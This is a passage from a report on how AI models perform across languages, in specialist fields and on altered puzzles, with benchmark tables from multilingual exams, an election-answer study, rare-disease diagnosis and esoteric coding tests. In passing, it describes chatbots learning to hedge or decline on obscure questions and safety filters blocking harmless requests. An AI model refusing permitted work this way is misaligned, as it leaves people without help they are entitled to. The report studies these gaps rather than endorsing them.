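| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

All four models did worst in Yoruba, where Haiku 5.5's score was 87% of its English score. That can mean more than twice as many mistakes. If Haiku 5.5 got 90% of the questions right in English, it would get about 78% right in Yoruba, so its error rate would rise from 10% to 22%.

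Anthropic ran these tests at the highest effort setting, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. People who use a lower setting may see larger gaps. Anthropic also left out questions that a safety filter blocked or the model didn't answer. These were at most 1.7% of the questions for any score, but that is slightly more than Fable 5.2's entire shortfall in Yoruba.

Anthropic published results in more languages for its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and ran the same exam on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

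| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Average of 15 high-resource languages | 89.2 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| Average of 12 low-resource languages | 79.2 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 90.3 |
| Igbo | 71.9 | 81.3 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Yoruba | 76.9 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 88.4 |
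| Kyrgyz | 81.4 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 88.1 |
| Largest gap to English | 19.9 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

Opus 4.8 got 17.1% of the questions wrong in Igbo and 7.1% wrong in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gaps.

The weakest language was Igbo for the Claude models, Yoruba for GPT-5.4 and Kyrgyz for Gemini. All three companies can draw on much the same public text, so scarcity alone doesn't explain why the rankings differ. Their choices about which text to collect and keep, or about post-training, probably matter too. The scores are not enough to distinguish these causes, because Anthropic tested only finished models. A language with little text online also tends to have few users in the logs, so scarce pretraining text and neglect in post-training would produce similar rankings.

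### How quickly the gap is closing

Anthropic has published comparable figures for several generations of its models in *Multilingual support*. The October 2025 version covered models from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4, and by June 2026 Anthropic had added Haiku 4.5 and others. Both versions used an older set of MMLU questions, professionally translated into 14 languages. The next table combines those results with the newer ones, again as a percentage of each model's English score.

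| Model | Exam | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | Older set | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Older set | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Sonnet 3.5 (second version) | Older set | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Older set | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Global-MMLU | 90.8% | 83.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Opus 4.1 | Older set | 89.8% | 80.3% |
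| Opus 4.8 | Global-MMLU | 96.0% | 90.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 98.3% | 96.3% |

Haiku's jump from 52.7% to 87.0% in Yoruba is hard to interpret because the exam changed. Comparisons within Global-MMLU are safer. The shortfall in Yoruba fell from 16.2% to 6.4% between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.5, and from 9.1% to 3.7% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5. Both are reductions of about 60%, although some of the improvement may come from testing the newer models at maximum effort.

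A gap can also narrow because English scores have little room left to rise. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the gap between English and Igbo shrank by 2.1 percentage points. Half a point came from lower English scores, and the rest came from higher Igbo scores. The gap might be wider on a harder exam, where English scores could still rise.

Even so, the improvement is substantial. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on this exam across all 42 languages, which is higher than the 92.9% that Opus 4.8, a leading Claude model released earlier in 2026, scored in English.

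Google's models have improved as well. In scores reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro averaged 91.8% on multilingual MMLU, up from 89.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Global PIQA, a test of everyday common sense in more than 100 languages, it averaged 93.4%, up from 91.5%. Neither average shows how well the models performed in their weakest languages.

OpenAI's earlier models scored much lower in African languages. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covered five of these languages. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 26.1% in Hausa and 6.1% in Amharic, while GPT-4o mini scored 93.9%, 58.5% and 42.7%. On Global-MMLU, GPT-5.4 scored 87.6% in Hausa and 89.1% in Amharic. The exams differ, but that is unlikely to account for changes this large.

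None of these companies reports how much each training stage contributed to the gains. Larger models, longer reasoning, more pretraining text and better post-training could all have contributed. But the amount of Yoruba on the web can hardly have changed much between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, so a shortage of text seems to be less of a fixed limit than it once did.

### What a high exam score can hide

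MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows no Yoruba at all would still get about 25% right by guessing. If $s$ is the share of correct answers, a standard correction for guessing is

$$c = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

If Haiku 4.5 scored 90% in English, its relative score of 52.7% in Yoruba would mean it answered 47.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly. Correcting for guessing would lower the scores to about 87% in English and 30% in Yoruba, so the model would have known about a third as much in Yoruba as in English, rather than half. The correction barely changes the results of the newest large models.

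A more serious limitation is that a multiple-choice test only requires the model to pick an option. The model may never have to write the language, like the models that solved Swahili puzzles by reasoning in English. A letter of condolence needs correct grammar, natural phrasing and a suitable level of formality. A grammatical letter could still read like a memo to a colleague. Anthropic warns that its multiple-choice tests may not capture fluency, grammar or cultural awareness.

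Translated questions also keep the subject matter of the original. A model could answer every translated question about American history correctly and still know little about land inheritance in Nigeria. Surangika Ranathunga, a computer scientist quoted in Massey University's *AI speaks English*, gives an example from mathematics problems that AI wrote for pupils in Sri Lanka. In one, a traveller from Britain brings Ceylon tea to Sri Lanka as a gift. Even if the arithmetic is sound, the problem is absurd because Ceylon tea comes from Sri Lanka.

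Translation can also make a model look worse. If the translator garbles a question, a model that handles the language well may still answer incorrectly.

Anthropic used two other exams that avoid some of these problems. INCLUDE takes its questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. On INCLUDE, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.6%, a little below their averages on Global-MMLU. On MILU, Opus 4.8 averaged 90.3% and Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0%. The results suggest that models have learned a good deal of local knowledge as well as translated facts. But both exams are multiple-choice, so neither tests how well models write in these languages.

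All these scores depend on people writing in the expected way. Anthropic advises customers to submit text in its native script, but many people type Hindi and Urdu in Latin letters. They may get worse results than the Hindi score suggests.

Many people's languages are not tested at all. Apart from Arabic, Global-MMLU includes only nine languages of Africa, a continent with more than 2,000. It includes no Indigenous language of the Americas or Australia, and it omits Welsh and Māori. Building a test in a language usually requires some digital text and willing translators, so the languages that models handle worst are probably among those missing. The narrowing gap in Yoruba is therefore weak evidence that the gap is also narrowing in omitted languages such as Quechua.

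### Understanding a language and writing it

Tests suggest that models understand African languages better than they write them. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares models on seven tasks. Every model did better on average in English than in African languages, and translating from English or French into an African language was notably harder than the other tasks. But Gemini 2.0 could sort texts by topic in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English.

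A model may need to know only a few words to recognise that a Zulu article is about sport, but it has to choose and inflect every word to translate a match report into Zulu. Averaging its scores on the two tasks would make it look moderately good at Zulu, even if it were excellent at reading and poor at writing. A developer has to score the two skills separately because some users want Zulu documents summarised in English and others want letters written in Zulu.

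The report attributes the gap to training data dominated by English. Scarce pretraining text could explain the difficulty with writing, since a model needs many examples to learn a language's forms. But post-training can also damage writing while leaving comprehension intact, as MiniMax's Japanese errors showed. These tests cannot distinguish between the two causes. The strongest models the report names, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, are also well behind current ones.

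*IrokoBench* (2024), an older benchmark, tested ten open and six proprietary models on questions that human translators had put into 16 African languages. In one setting, the models received the questions translated back into English. If a model fails a question in Hausa but answers the English translation correctly, it has the necessary knowledge and reasoning but cannot apply them in Hausa. All the models performed far worse in African languages than in languages such as English. Swahili was an exception, which *IrokoBench* attributes to the amount of Swahili on the web.

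The clearest evidence of missing pretraining comes from a very small model. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) tested Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on translation in 31 African languages. The model's average score was 2.27 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many word sequences match a reference translation. Fine-tuning produced usable translation in languages such as Fula, Wolof and Kikongo, which the model could hardly translate before. In Twi, the fine-tuned model scored 46.8 on a related measure, compared with 31.5 for Google Translate. Fine-tuning supplied an ability that the original model barely had, so neglect in post-training probably does not explain its absence. Results from a model this small are weak evidence of how well a leading commercial model handles Wolof.

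In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) argue that leading models support the languages with the most speakers first, much as frequency weighting would, and that this leaves coverage patchy within any one region. They built two models for Uganda on Alibaba's Qwen 3 and report the best comprehension yet in most of the country's languages. A regional developer can give weight to languages that would rarely appear in a worldwide usage log. The result shows that extra training helps, but not whether Qwen 3 lacked these languages mainly because of its pretraining or its post-training.

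### Higher costs for the same text

Speakers of some languages also pay more and can fit less text into a conversation, because their languages take more tokens to write. A developer fixes the model's vocabulary of tokens before pretraining. Common English words usually get a token each, while a word in a rare language may take many. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measures how many tokens various vocabularies need in other languages for each token of English.

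| Language | OpenAI, older (cl100k) | OpenAI, newer (o200k) | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hausa | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Swahili | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Yoruba | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Zulu | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Amharic | 9.7 | 7.4 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

With OpenAI's newer vocabulary, a business that pays by the token would pay 7.4 times as much to process a text in Amharic as in English. A model that could hold 100,000 tokens at once would have room for only as much Amharic text as would take about 13,600 tokens in English.

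Newer vocabularies have reduced the penalty in every language in the table. Amharic, which has its own script, improved most, from 9.7 tokens with Llama 3.1 to 3.1 with Llama 4. The penalty arises before pretraining begins, so changing the mix of requests in post-training wouldn't remove it. It doesn't necessarily lower the quality of answers, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 89% in Amharic.

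### Counting web addresses instead of testing models

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, measures the gap through the supply of text. The economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler plotted the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in that language. The comparison amounts to a ratio:

$$r_k = \frac{\text{language } k\text{'s share of web addresses}}{\text{language } k\text{'s share of speakers}}$$

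Mahler found that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Languages of wealthy countries are well represented, but languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries, including some with hundreds of millions of speakers, are underrepresented. If a language had 2% of the world's speakers but 0.1% of web addresses, its share of addresses divided by its share of speakers would be 0.05, compared with 1 for equal representation.

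Mahler's count of web addresses supports the view that scarce pretraining text is one cause of weak performance, because developers collect much of that text from the web. But Mahler tested no models, so the count doesn't measure how well AI speaks any language. It is also only a rough measure of training text, since a web address can lead to a book or to a single line of advertising. Developers discard many pages, repeat others during training, and can add printed material and synthetic text that the count leaves out.

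The link between how much text a language has online and how well models score in it also seems to be weakening. Fable 5.2's scores in Hindi, Bengali and Swahili are all within 1% of its English score, although all three languages have a far smaller web presence than English. The number of web addresses in a language may now better indicate how much work a developer has to put into that language than how well the finished model performs in it.

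### Election answers in Spanish

If scarce text were the only problem, Spanish speakers should get nearly the same service as English speakers. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online manipulation, tested whether they do. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about how to vote in ten US states, with 15 questions per state in each language. Current and former election officials helped make the questions realistic, and the models could search the web.

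The researchers wrote a full answer to each question from official sources. A language model then compared the chatbots' answers with it, and seven analysts made the final judgments. An answer counted as accurate and complete only if it included what the voter needed to act, such as a deadline. Overall, 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones met this standard.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
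|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

With 900 answers in each language, the overall gap of 16 points is much too large to be due to chance. Each model gave only 150 answers per language, so the gaps of 7 points for GPT-5.5 and 10 for Grok are less certain. A model could perform strongly in English and still have a sizeable gap, as Gemini did.

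On Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Sonnet 4.6's average score in 15 high-resource languages, including Spanish, was 97% of its English score. But it gave complete answers to election questions in Spanish only about 78% as often as in English. The election questions required the model to find current rules, decide which details mattered and explain them, none of which Global-MMLU tests.

#### Why the Spanish answers were worse

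Most of the gap came from omissions. Outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish, which accounts for about six of the 16 points. The rest came from answers that had the main fact right but left out something a voter needed, such as the option to cast a provisional ballot without the required identification. When someone asked in Spanish whether they could vote by mail, 42% of the answers were complete, 35 points fewer than in English. Literal translation also caused confusion, for example by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

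The models had evidently learned Spanish and often knew the basic rule, so scarce pretraining text is a poor explanation for most of this gap. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that general improvements in models are unlikely to fix the problem, and they urge developers to check that non-English answers are complete. The evidence points toward post-training, which teaches a model how thorough to be and when to search, but it isn't proof because nobody compared the models before and after post-training.

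Differences in searching could explain part of the gap. On a separate set of prompts containing false or misleading claims, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers cited no source. Among answers to ordinary voting questions that cited no source, only a third were complete overall, and less than a tenth in Spanish. If Spanish answers to ordinary questions lacked sources as often as those to the misleading prompts, and searching would have made the unsourced answers as good as the sourced ones, then reducing the unsourced share from one in six to 3% would close roughly half of the 16-point gap.

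Another possible reason, which ISD attributes to de la Fuente, is that fewer sources are available in Spanish. There may be plenty of Spanish text in general but little about absentee ballots in Minnesota. But a chatbot could still read the official English page and answer in Spanish, and the models cited similar kinds of sources in both languages, so a shortage of Spanish sources is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

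The study has other limits. The researchers asked each question once and chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, where models were more likely to make mistakes. They tested five of the models through programming interfaces rather than the apps voters use. These choices make the exact percentages unreliable estimates of everyday performance, but they applied to both languages, so they are less likely to have caused the gap between the two.

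An earlier test found a similar difference. Before the 2024 election, Fortune (2024) reported that more than half of AI models' Spanish answers about elections contained incorrect information, compared with 43% in English. The questions and grading differed from ISD's, so the lower error rates in 2026 are only weak evidence of improvement. They give no sign that the accuracy gap between the two languages has narrowed as quickly as it has on translated exams.

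### Safety across languages

Companies often use separate models as safety filters, which check requests and answers against a set of rules. A weak filter can harm users by letting dangerous answers through or by blocking harmless requests. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests such filters in African languages with rules that reflect local culture. It scores them by F1, a measure that falls when a filter misses violations or raises false alarms. Every family of models did best in English, where the highest score was 98.56 out of 100. *UbuntuGuard* warns that English results are a misleading guide to safety in low-resource languages.

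It attributes the gap to filters that developers have optimised mainly on English data. If so, the gap is partly a post-training problem, and more safety examples in other languages could reduce it. But a filter also has to understand the text it checks, so weak pretraining in a language could lower the filter's scores too.

Models seem to reject false claims almost as reliably in Spanish as in English, at least when the claims are well known. In the ISD study, models rejected false or misleading claims about elections in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Journalists had already checked many of these claims, which probably made them easier to reject. But only 69% of the Spanish answers directed the user to an official source, compared with 81% of the English ones.

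In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audited the ten leading chatbots in seven languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English, although all three are widely spoken. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses either contained a false claim or failed to answer. Both languages have a great deal of digital text, so a shortage of text is an unlikely cause. The quality of the news sources in each language may matter more, and post-training may also play a part, but an audit of finished chatbots cannot separate the two effects.

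## How well do current models serve specialists and people with unusual requests?

The strongest models can do specialist work well, and tools can help them succeed even in programming languages that almost nobody uses. They are less reliable on facts that few documents mention, such as the signs of a very rare disease. When an unusual request closely resembles a common one, they also tend to give the answer that the common request calls for.

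### How models lose rare facts

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on information that appears rarely in training text. Much of the knowledge loss it describes happens in pretraining. Each piece of text adjusts the model slightly, so the model gets about a ten-thousandth as much training on a fact that appears ten times as on one that appears 100,000 times, and later text can overwrite what it learned. The model can also reduce its error by guessing what is typical. For example, "peasant" is a good guess for the occupation of an obscure person born in eighteenth-century France, though it is sometimes wrong.

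The way models store information makes this worse. A model has to represent more features than its internal vectors have dimensions, so features overlap. Theoretical work cited in the review suggests that most of the resulting interference falls on rare features.

Post-training can then suppress knowledge that a model gained in pretraining. Reward models usually learn from fairly small datasets dominated by common requests. If a reward model penalises wrong answers, a chatbot can learn to hedge or decline whenever a question is obscure.

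Sampling can also exclude a rare fact from a model's answer. Many chatbots use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 90%, and discards the rest. If a model gives four surnames probabilities of 70%, 15%, 8% and 5%, the first three add up to 93%, so the fourth cannot be chosen even if it is correct.

Among these causes, frequency weighting in post-training can directly explain only the hedging and the generic answers. Rarity in pretraining is enough to produce a weakness by itself, as Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) found in *LongTail-Swap*. They tested 16 small pretrained models whose training text they could search, so they knew how often each word had appeared. For example, the models had to prefer a sentence about a cat sleeping on a mat to one about a boat sleeping on a mat. In models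 trained on 10 million words, accuracy was lower for rare words than for frequent ones, by about 32 points on word meaning and about 13 points on grammatical agreement.

Adding retrieved text to the prompt improved almost all the models' scores on meaning but not on grammar. Looking a word up seems to make up for missing knowledge better than for missing practice. However, these models had about 150 million parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots.

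Average exam scores hide models' weaknesses in less popular subjects because most questions come from widely taught ones. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a medical imaging system that has high overall accuracy but consistently misses a rare but aggressive cancer. Models make more errors on less popular subjects without becoming correspondingly less confident, so users get little warning.

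### Rare diseases

Medicine is a good place to measure the effect of rarity because doctors have estimates of how many people have each disease. *MeDxAgent* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient and make a diagnosis. The table compares its accuracy with a simpler baseline's.

| Disease | Baseline | Several agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 56.3% | 61.1% | 4.8 points |
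| Uncommon | 55.4% | 64.5% | 9.1 points |
| Rare | 37.1% | 49.0% | 11.9 points |

The extra agents cut the gap between common and rare diseases from 19.2 to 12.1 points. One agent summarises the conversation, which seems to help most when the important findings are few and scattered, as they often are in rare diseases. Even so, the full system did worse on rare diseases than the baseline did on common ones.

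The size of such a gap depends on whether the tester counts cases or diseases. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) measured how often eight small language models and a retriever ranked the correct disease first. The retriever is a program that looks up diseases matching a patient's signs and symptoms.

| | Less-rare diseases, each case counts once | Less-rare diseases, each disease counts once | Ultra-rare diseases, each case counts once | Ultra-rare diseases, each disease counts once |
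|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small language models | 7–41% | about 10% | 0.7–4.6% | 1.3–4.9% |
| Retriever | 31.4% | 12.7% | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The best language model's 41% came largely from a few famous diseases with many cases. When every disease counted equally, the models' accuracy on less-rare diseases was only about 10%. Counting every case equally is a form of frequency weighting, and here it made the models look much more broadly competent than they were. The retriever's accuracy held up on ultra-rare diseases because it had a description of each one, however few patients had it.

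*MoBayes* (2026) also separates medical knowledge from the language model. It uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of disease $d$ given symptoms $s$ is

$$P(d \mid s) \propto P(d)\,P(s \mid d)$$

Here $P(d)$ is how common the disease is and $P(s \mid d)$ is how often it causes those symptoms. A language model learns both from the same text, so it can give a rare disease a low starting probability and also learn its symptoms poorly. *MoBayes* keeps the symptom information in a separate table that can be as detailed for a rare disease as for a common one. Its performance barely changed with rarity, even when the small model GPT-5.4-nano handled the language. The much larger GPT-5.4, used alone, got sharply worse on rare diseases. The test covered only 49 diseases, though, and "rare" meant the 16 least common of them.

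Rare diseases are harder to diagnose from real hospital records. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 1,000 patients, and medical students confirmed rare diseases in 145 of them. The researchers gave five open models each patient's signs and symptoms, about 128 on average, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, included the correct disease in 40.1% of cases and ranked it first in 20.3%. Models did better when a patient's symptoms matched the standard description of the disease, so some of the failures involved patients who were unusual even for their disease. The study did not compare these results with results for common diseases or test the leading commercial models.

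Commercial models can do much better on tidier cases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correctly diagnosed 36 of 40 cases, with one case per disease. With so few cases, a score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 77% to 96%. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* that language models still diagnose rare diseases less accurately than traditional decision-support tools. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a review of studies up to February 2026, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the evidence fragmented.

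*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* compared four models on one common lung disease and one rare disease. Additional patient findings improved the diagnosis of the rare disease, but the models still had trouble weighing the evidence with the complete record. This is weak evidence about the effect of rarity, because the comparison covers only two diseases and the rare one may be harder to diagnose for other reasons.

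These results also do not identify post-training as the cause. Rare diseases have few case reports in the pretraining text as well as few questions in the logs, and *One Score, Two Decisions* states that it does not separate the effect of a disease's rarity from the effect of how often texts mention it.

### Programming languages with few users

Programming allows a cleaner comparison, because a tester can set the same problem in a popular language and an obscure one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five languages invented mainly as curiosities. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than about 11%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. Three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 points.

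In a follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave coding agents the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions to each problem. The table gives GPT-5.4's results from both studies. For comparison, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lists 684,596 projects under Python.

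| Language | Projects on GitHub | One attempt | Up to five attempts with error messages | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The strongest agents often avoided writing the obscure language by turning the rare task into a common one that they could already do. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. The agent then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed. When the researchers banned this method, Opus 4.6's score in Brainfuck fell from 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29.

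Weaker agents got much less from the same tools. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, solved 11.3% of the problems across the four languages. On SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of repairing Python code, it scored 76.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2%. A customer who looked only at that test would have expected the two to perform almost equally.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice about the successful method. A small library of ready-made Python code raised its score to 64. The same library raised the smaller Haiku 4.5's score from 4 to 7.

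These languages exaggerate the effect of rarity because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. A company's private software libraries are a more practical example, and documentation helps with them only modestly. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), providing exactly the right documentation raised Llama 3.1 70B's success rate from 35.9% to 44.2% and DeepSeek-V3's from 30.0% to 39.0%. In one failure, a model was given the instructions but skipped a conversion they required. Both models are old, and neither could test and correct its code as the agents did.

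Poor test design can make rare programming languages look easier. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) found that the best models scored higher in four less popular languages than in four popular ones. Its designers had used a weaker model to remove easy problems, but that model failed many easy problems in the less popular languages, so those problems stayed in the test. The spread between models is more informative, with average scores ranging from 50.4 to 53.8 in the popular languages and from 45.3 to 62.0 in the others. Developers seem to differ more in how well they cover the less popular languages.

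### Local law

Models show a similar gap in law between general skill and local knowledge. According to Badhe and colleagues, GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, but models often invented answers about local statutes, lower-court procedures and rarely cited cases. Courts have penalised lawyers for submitting citations that chatbots made up. Much of this evidence comes from older models, and questions about a town's building rules differ from bar exam questions in other ways besides being rarer.

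Search should help models answer questions about local law, since statutes are often online, but search engines can favour popular documents, and the model still has to recognise which rule applies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's election study partly tested how well models handle local law when they can search. Even in English, many answers left out details that voters needed. The best model did much better than most of the others, so much of the failure was avoidable with the technology of the time.

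### Rare in the logs but well trained

Specialist requests can get a lot of attention in training even if they are rare in the logs. Developers have a commercial reason to make models better at work that a few customers pay well for, and some hire professionals to write examples of it. They can also train cheaply on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics and code, even if users rarely ask for them.

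A computer can grade a Brainfuck program perfectly, but Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have no economic reason to train on a language with almost no practical use. A correct diagnosis of a rare disease can be very valuable, but confirming it takes a specialist and often laboratory tests. Answers about local law are also hard to check, and the correct answer can change when a council passes new rules. Specialists whose work is neither lucrative for the developer nor easy to grade are therefore the most likely to depend on whatever the model learned from common requests and general text.

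### Familiar puzzles with a changed answer

A person can also make an unusual request about a common subject. Researchers test how models handle such requests by changing a few words in a famous puzzle so that the usual answer is no longer correct.

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so that the question needed no trick. They gave 30 such pairs to nine models and 100 people.

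| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about nine in ten of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. To test whether memorization was the cause, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that reproduced a riddle more closely were more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. This may be why the small Haiku 4.5 beat the much larger Opus 4.6 on altered riddles.

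The models in this study answered without extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. But reasoning doesn't remove the problem. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivially easy. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 87.6% of the originals but 74.2% of the easy versions. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, fell from 75.3% to 19.6%.

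One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. With these numbers it is impossible, and the proof takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 answered the easy version correctly, but it used the method of the original proof and didn't notice that the purple and yellow chameleons could be paired.

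Malek and colleagues then reworded 64 of the easy puzzles without changing the logic, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and all nine models did better. The models could do more of the reasoning than their first scores suggested, but wording from well-known puzzles had led them to give those puzzles' usual answers.

Other tests have found the same pattern. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. The models often confidently repeated the memorised solution to the original puzzle. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) altered the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant does better by switching doors. In the altered version switching was wrong, but several models still recommended it.

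One could fairly object that this isn't a failure, because if almost everyone who mentions the cowboy wants the original riddle, a model that always answers "the horse" will nearly always be right. Fascendini and colleagues accept that such a guess may be statistically rational but reply that the model still hasn't checked what the user is asking. The objection defends serving the frequency-weighted average, which leaves the person with the altered question with a wrong answer. But these riddles are all over the web, so pretraining alone could have taught models the usual answers. The results therefore show that frequency can cause this error, but not that it did so through post-training.

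### Instructions that break conventions

Post-training is a more plausible cause when a chatbot ignores an instruction about the form of its answer. Good answers in SFT data tend to follow the same conventions, such as correct spelling, tidy lists and commented code. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 requests in English and Chinese that go against such conventions. Some ask for prose without paragraph breaks, deliberate spelling mistakes or a set number of wrong answers. Others contain a flawed question that the model should correct. The table gives scores out of 100 for the English requests.

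| Model | All eight types | Flawed questions | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.7 | 56.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 60.0 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 67.2 | 29.6 | 47.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 54.2 | 5.9 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 40.3 | 34.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

The standard version of Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on a test of ordinary instructions but fifteenth on this one, a difference that a developer who tested only ordinary instructions would have missed.

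Zhang and colleagues blame "cognitive inertia", a tendency to repeat the patterns of SFT. They didn't compare base models with post-trained ones, so this explanation is an inference, but another of their experiments suggests that the ability was often present. When they drew 32 answers to each request from each of five models and kept the best, four of the models scored around 90 or higher. A high score on this test doesn't require much reliability, since a model that gets a request right only 7% of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in 32 tries. But the result does mean that the models could produce suitable answers, and that further post-training could probably make those answers more likely.

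Reasoning usually helped, perhaps because it let the model detect when its first response broke the rules. The exception was flawed questions, on which the reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B and the smaller Qwen3-30B did far worse than the standard versions. This may be because RL on problems with known answers rewards a model for always giving an answer.

The test is dated because developers have replaced all these models. Its designers also admit that many of the requests have little practical use and compare them to IQ test questions. However, an ordinary user could easily send a flawed question by accident.

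#### A worksheet with a misprint

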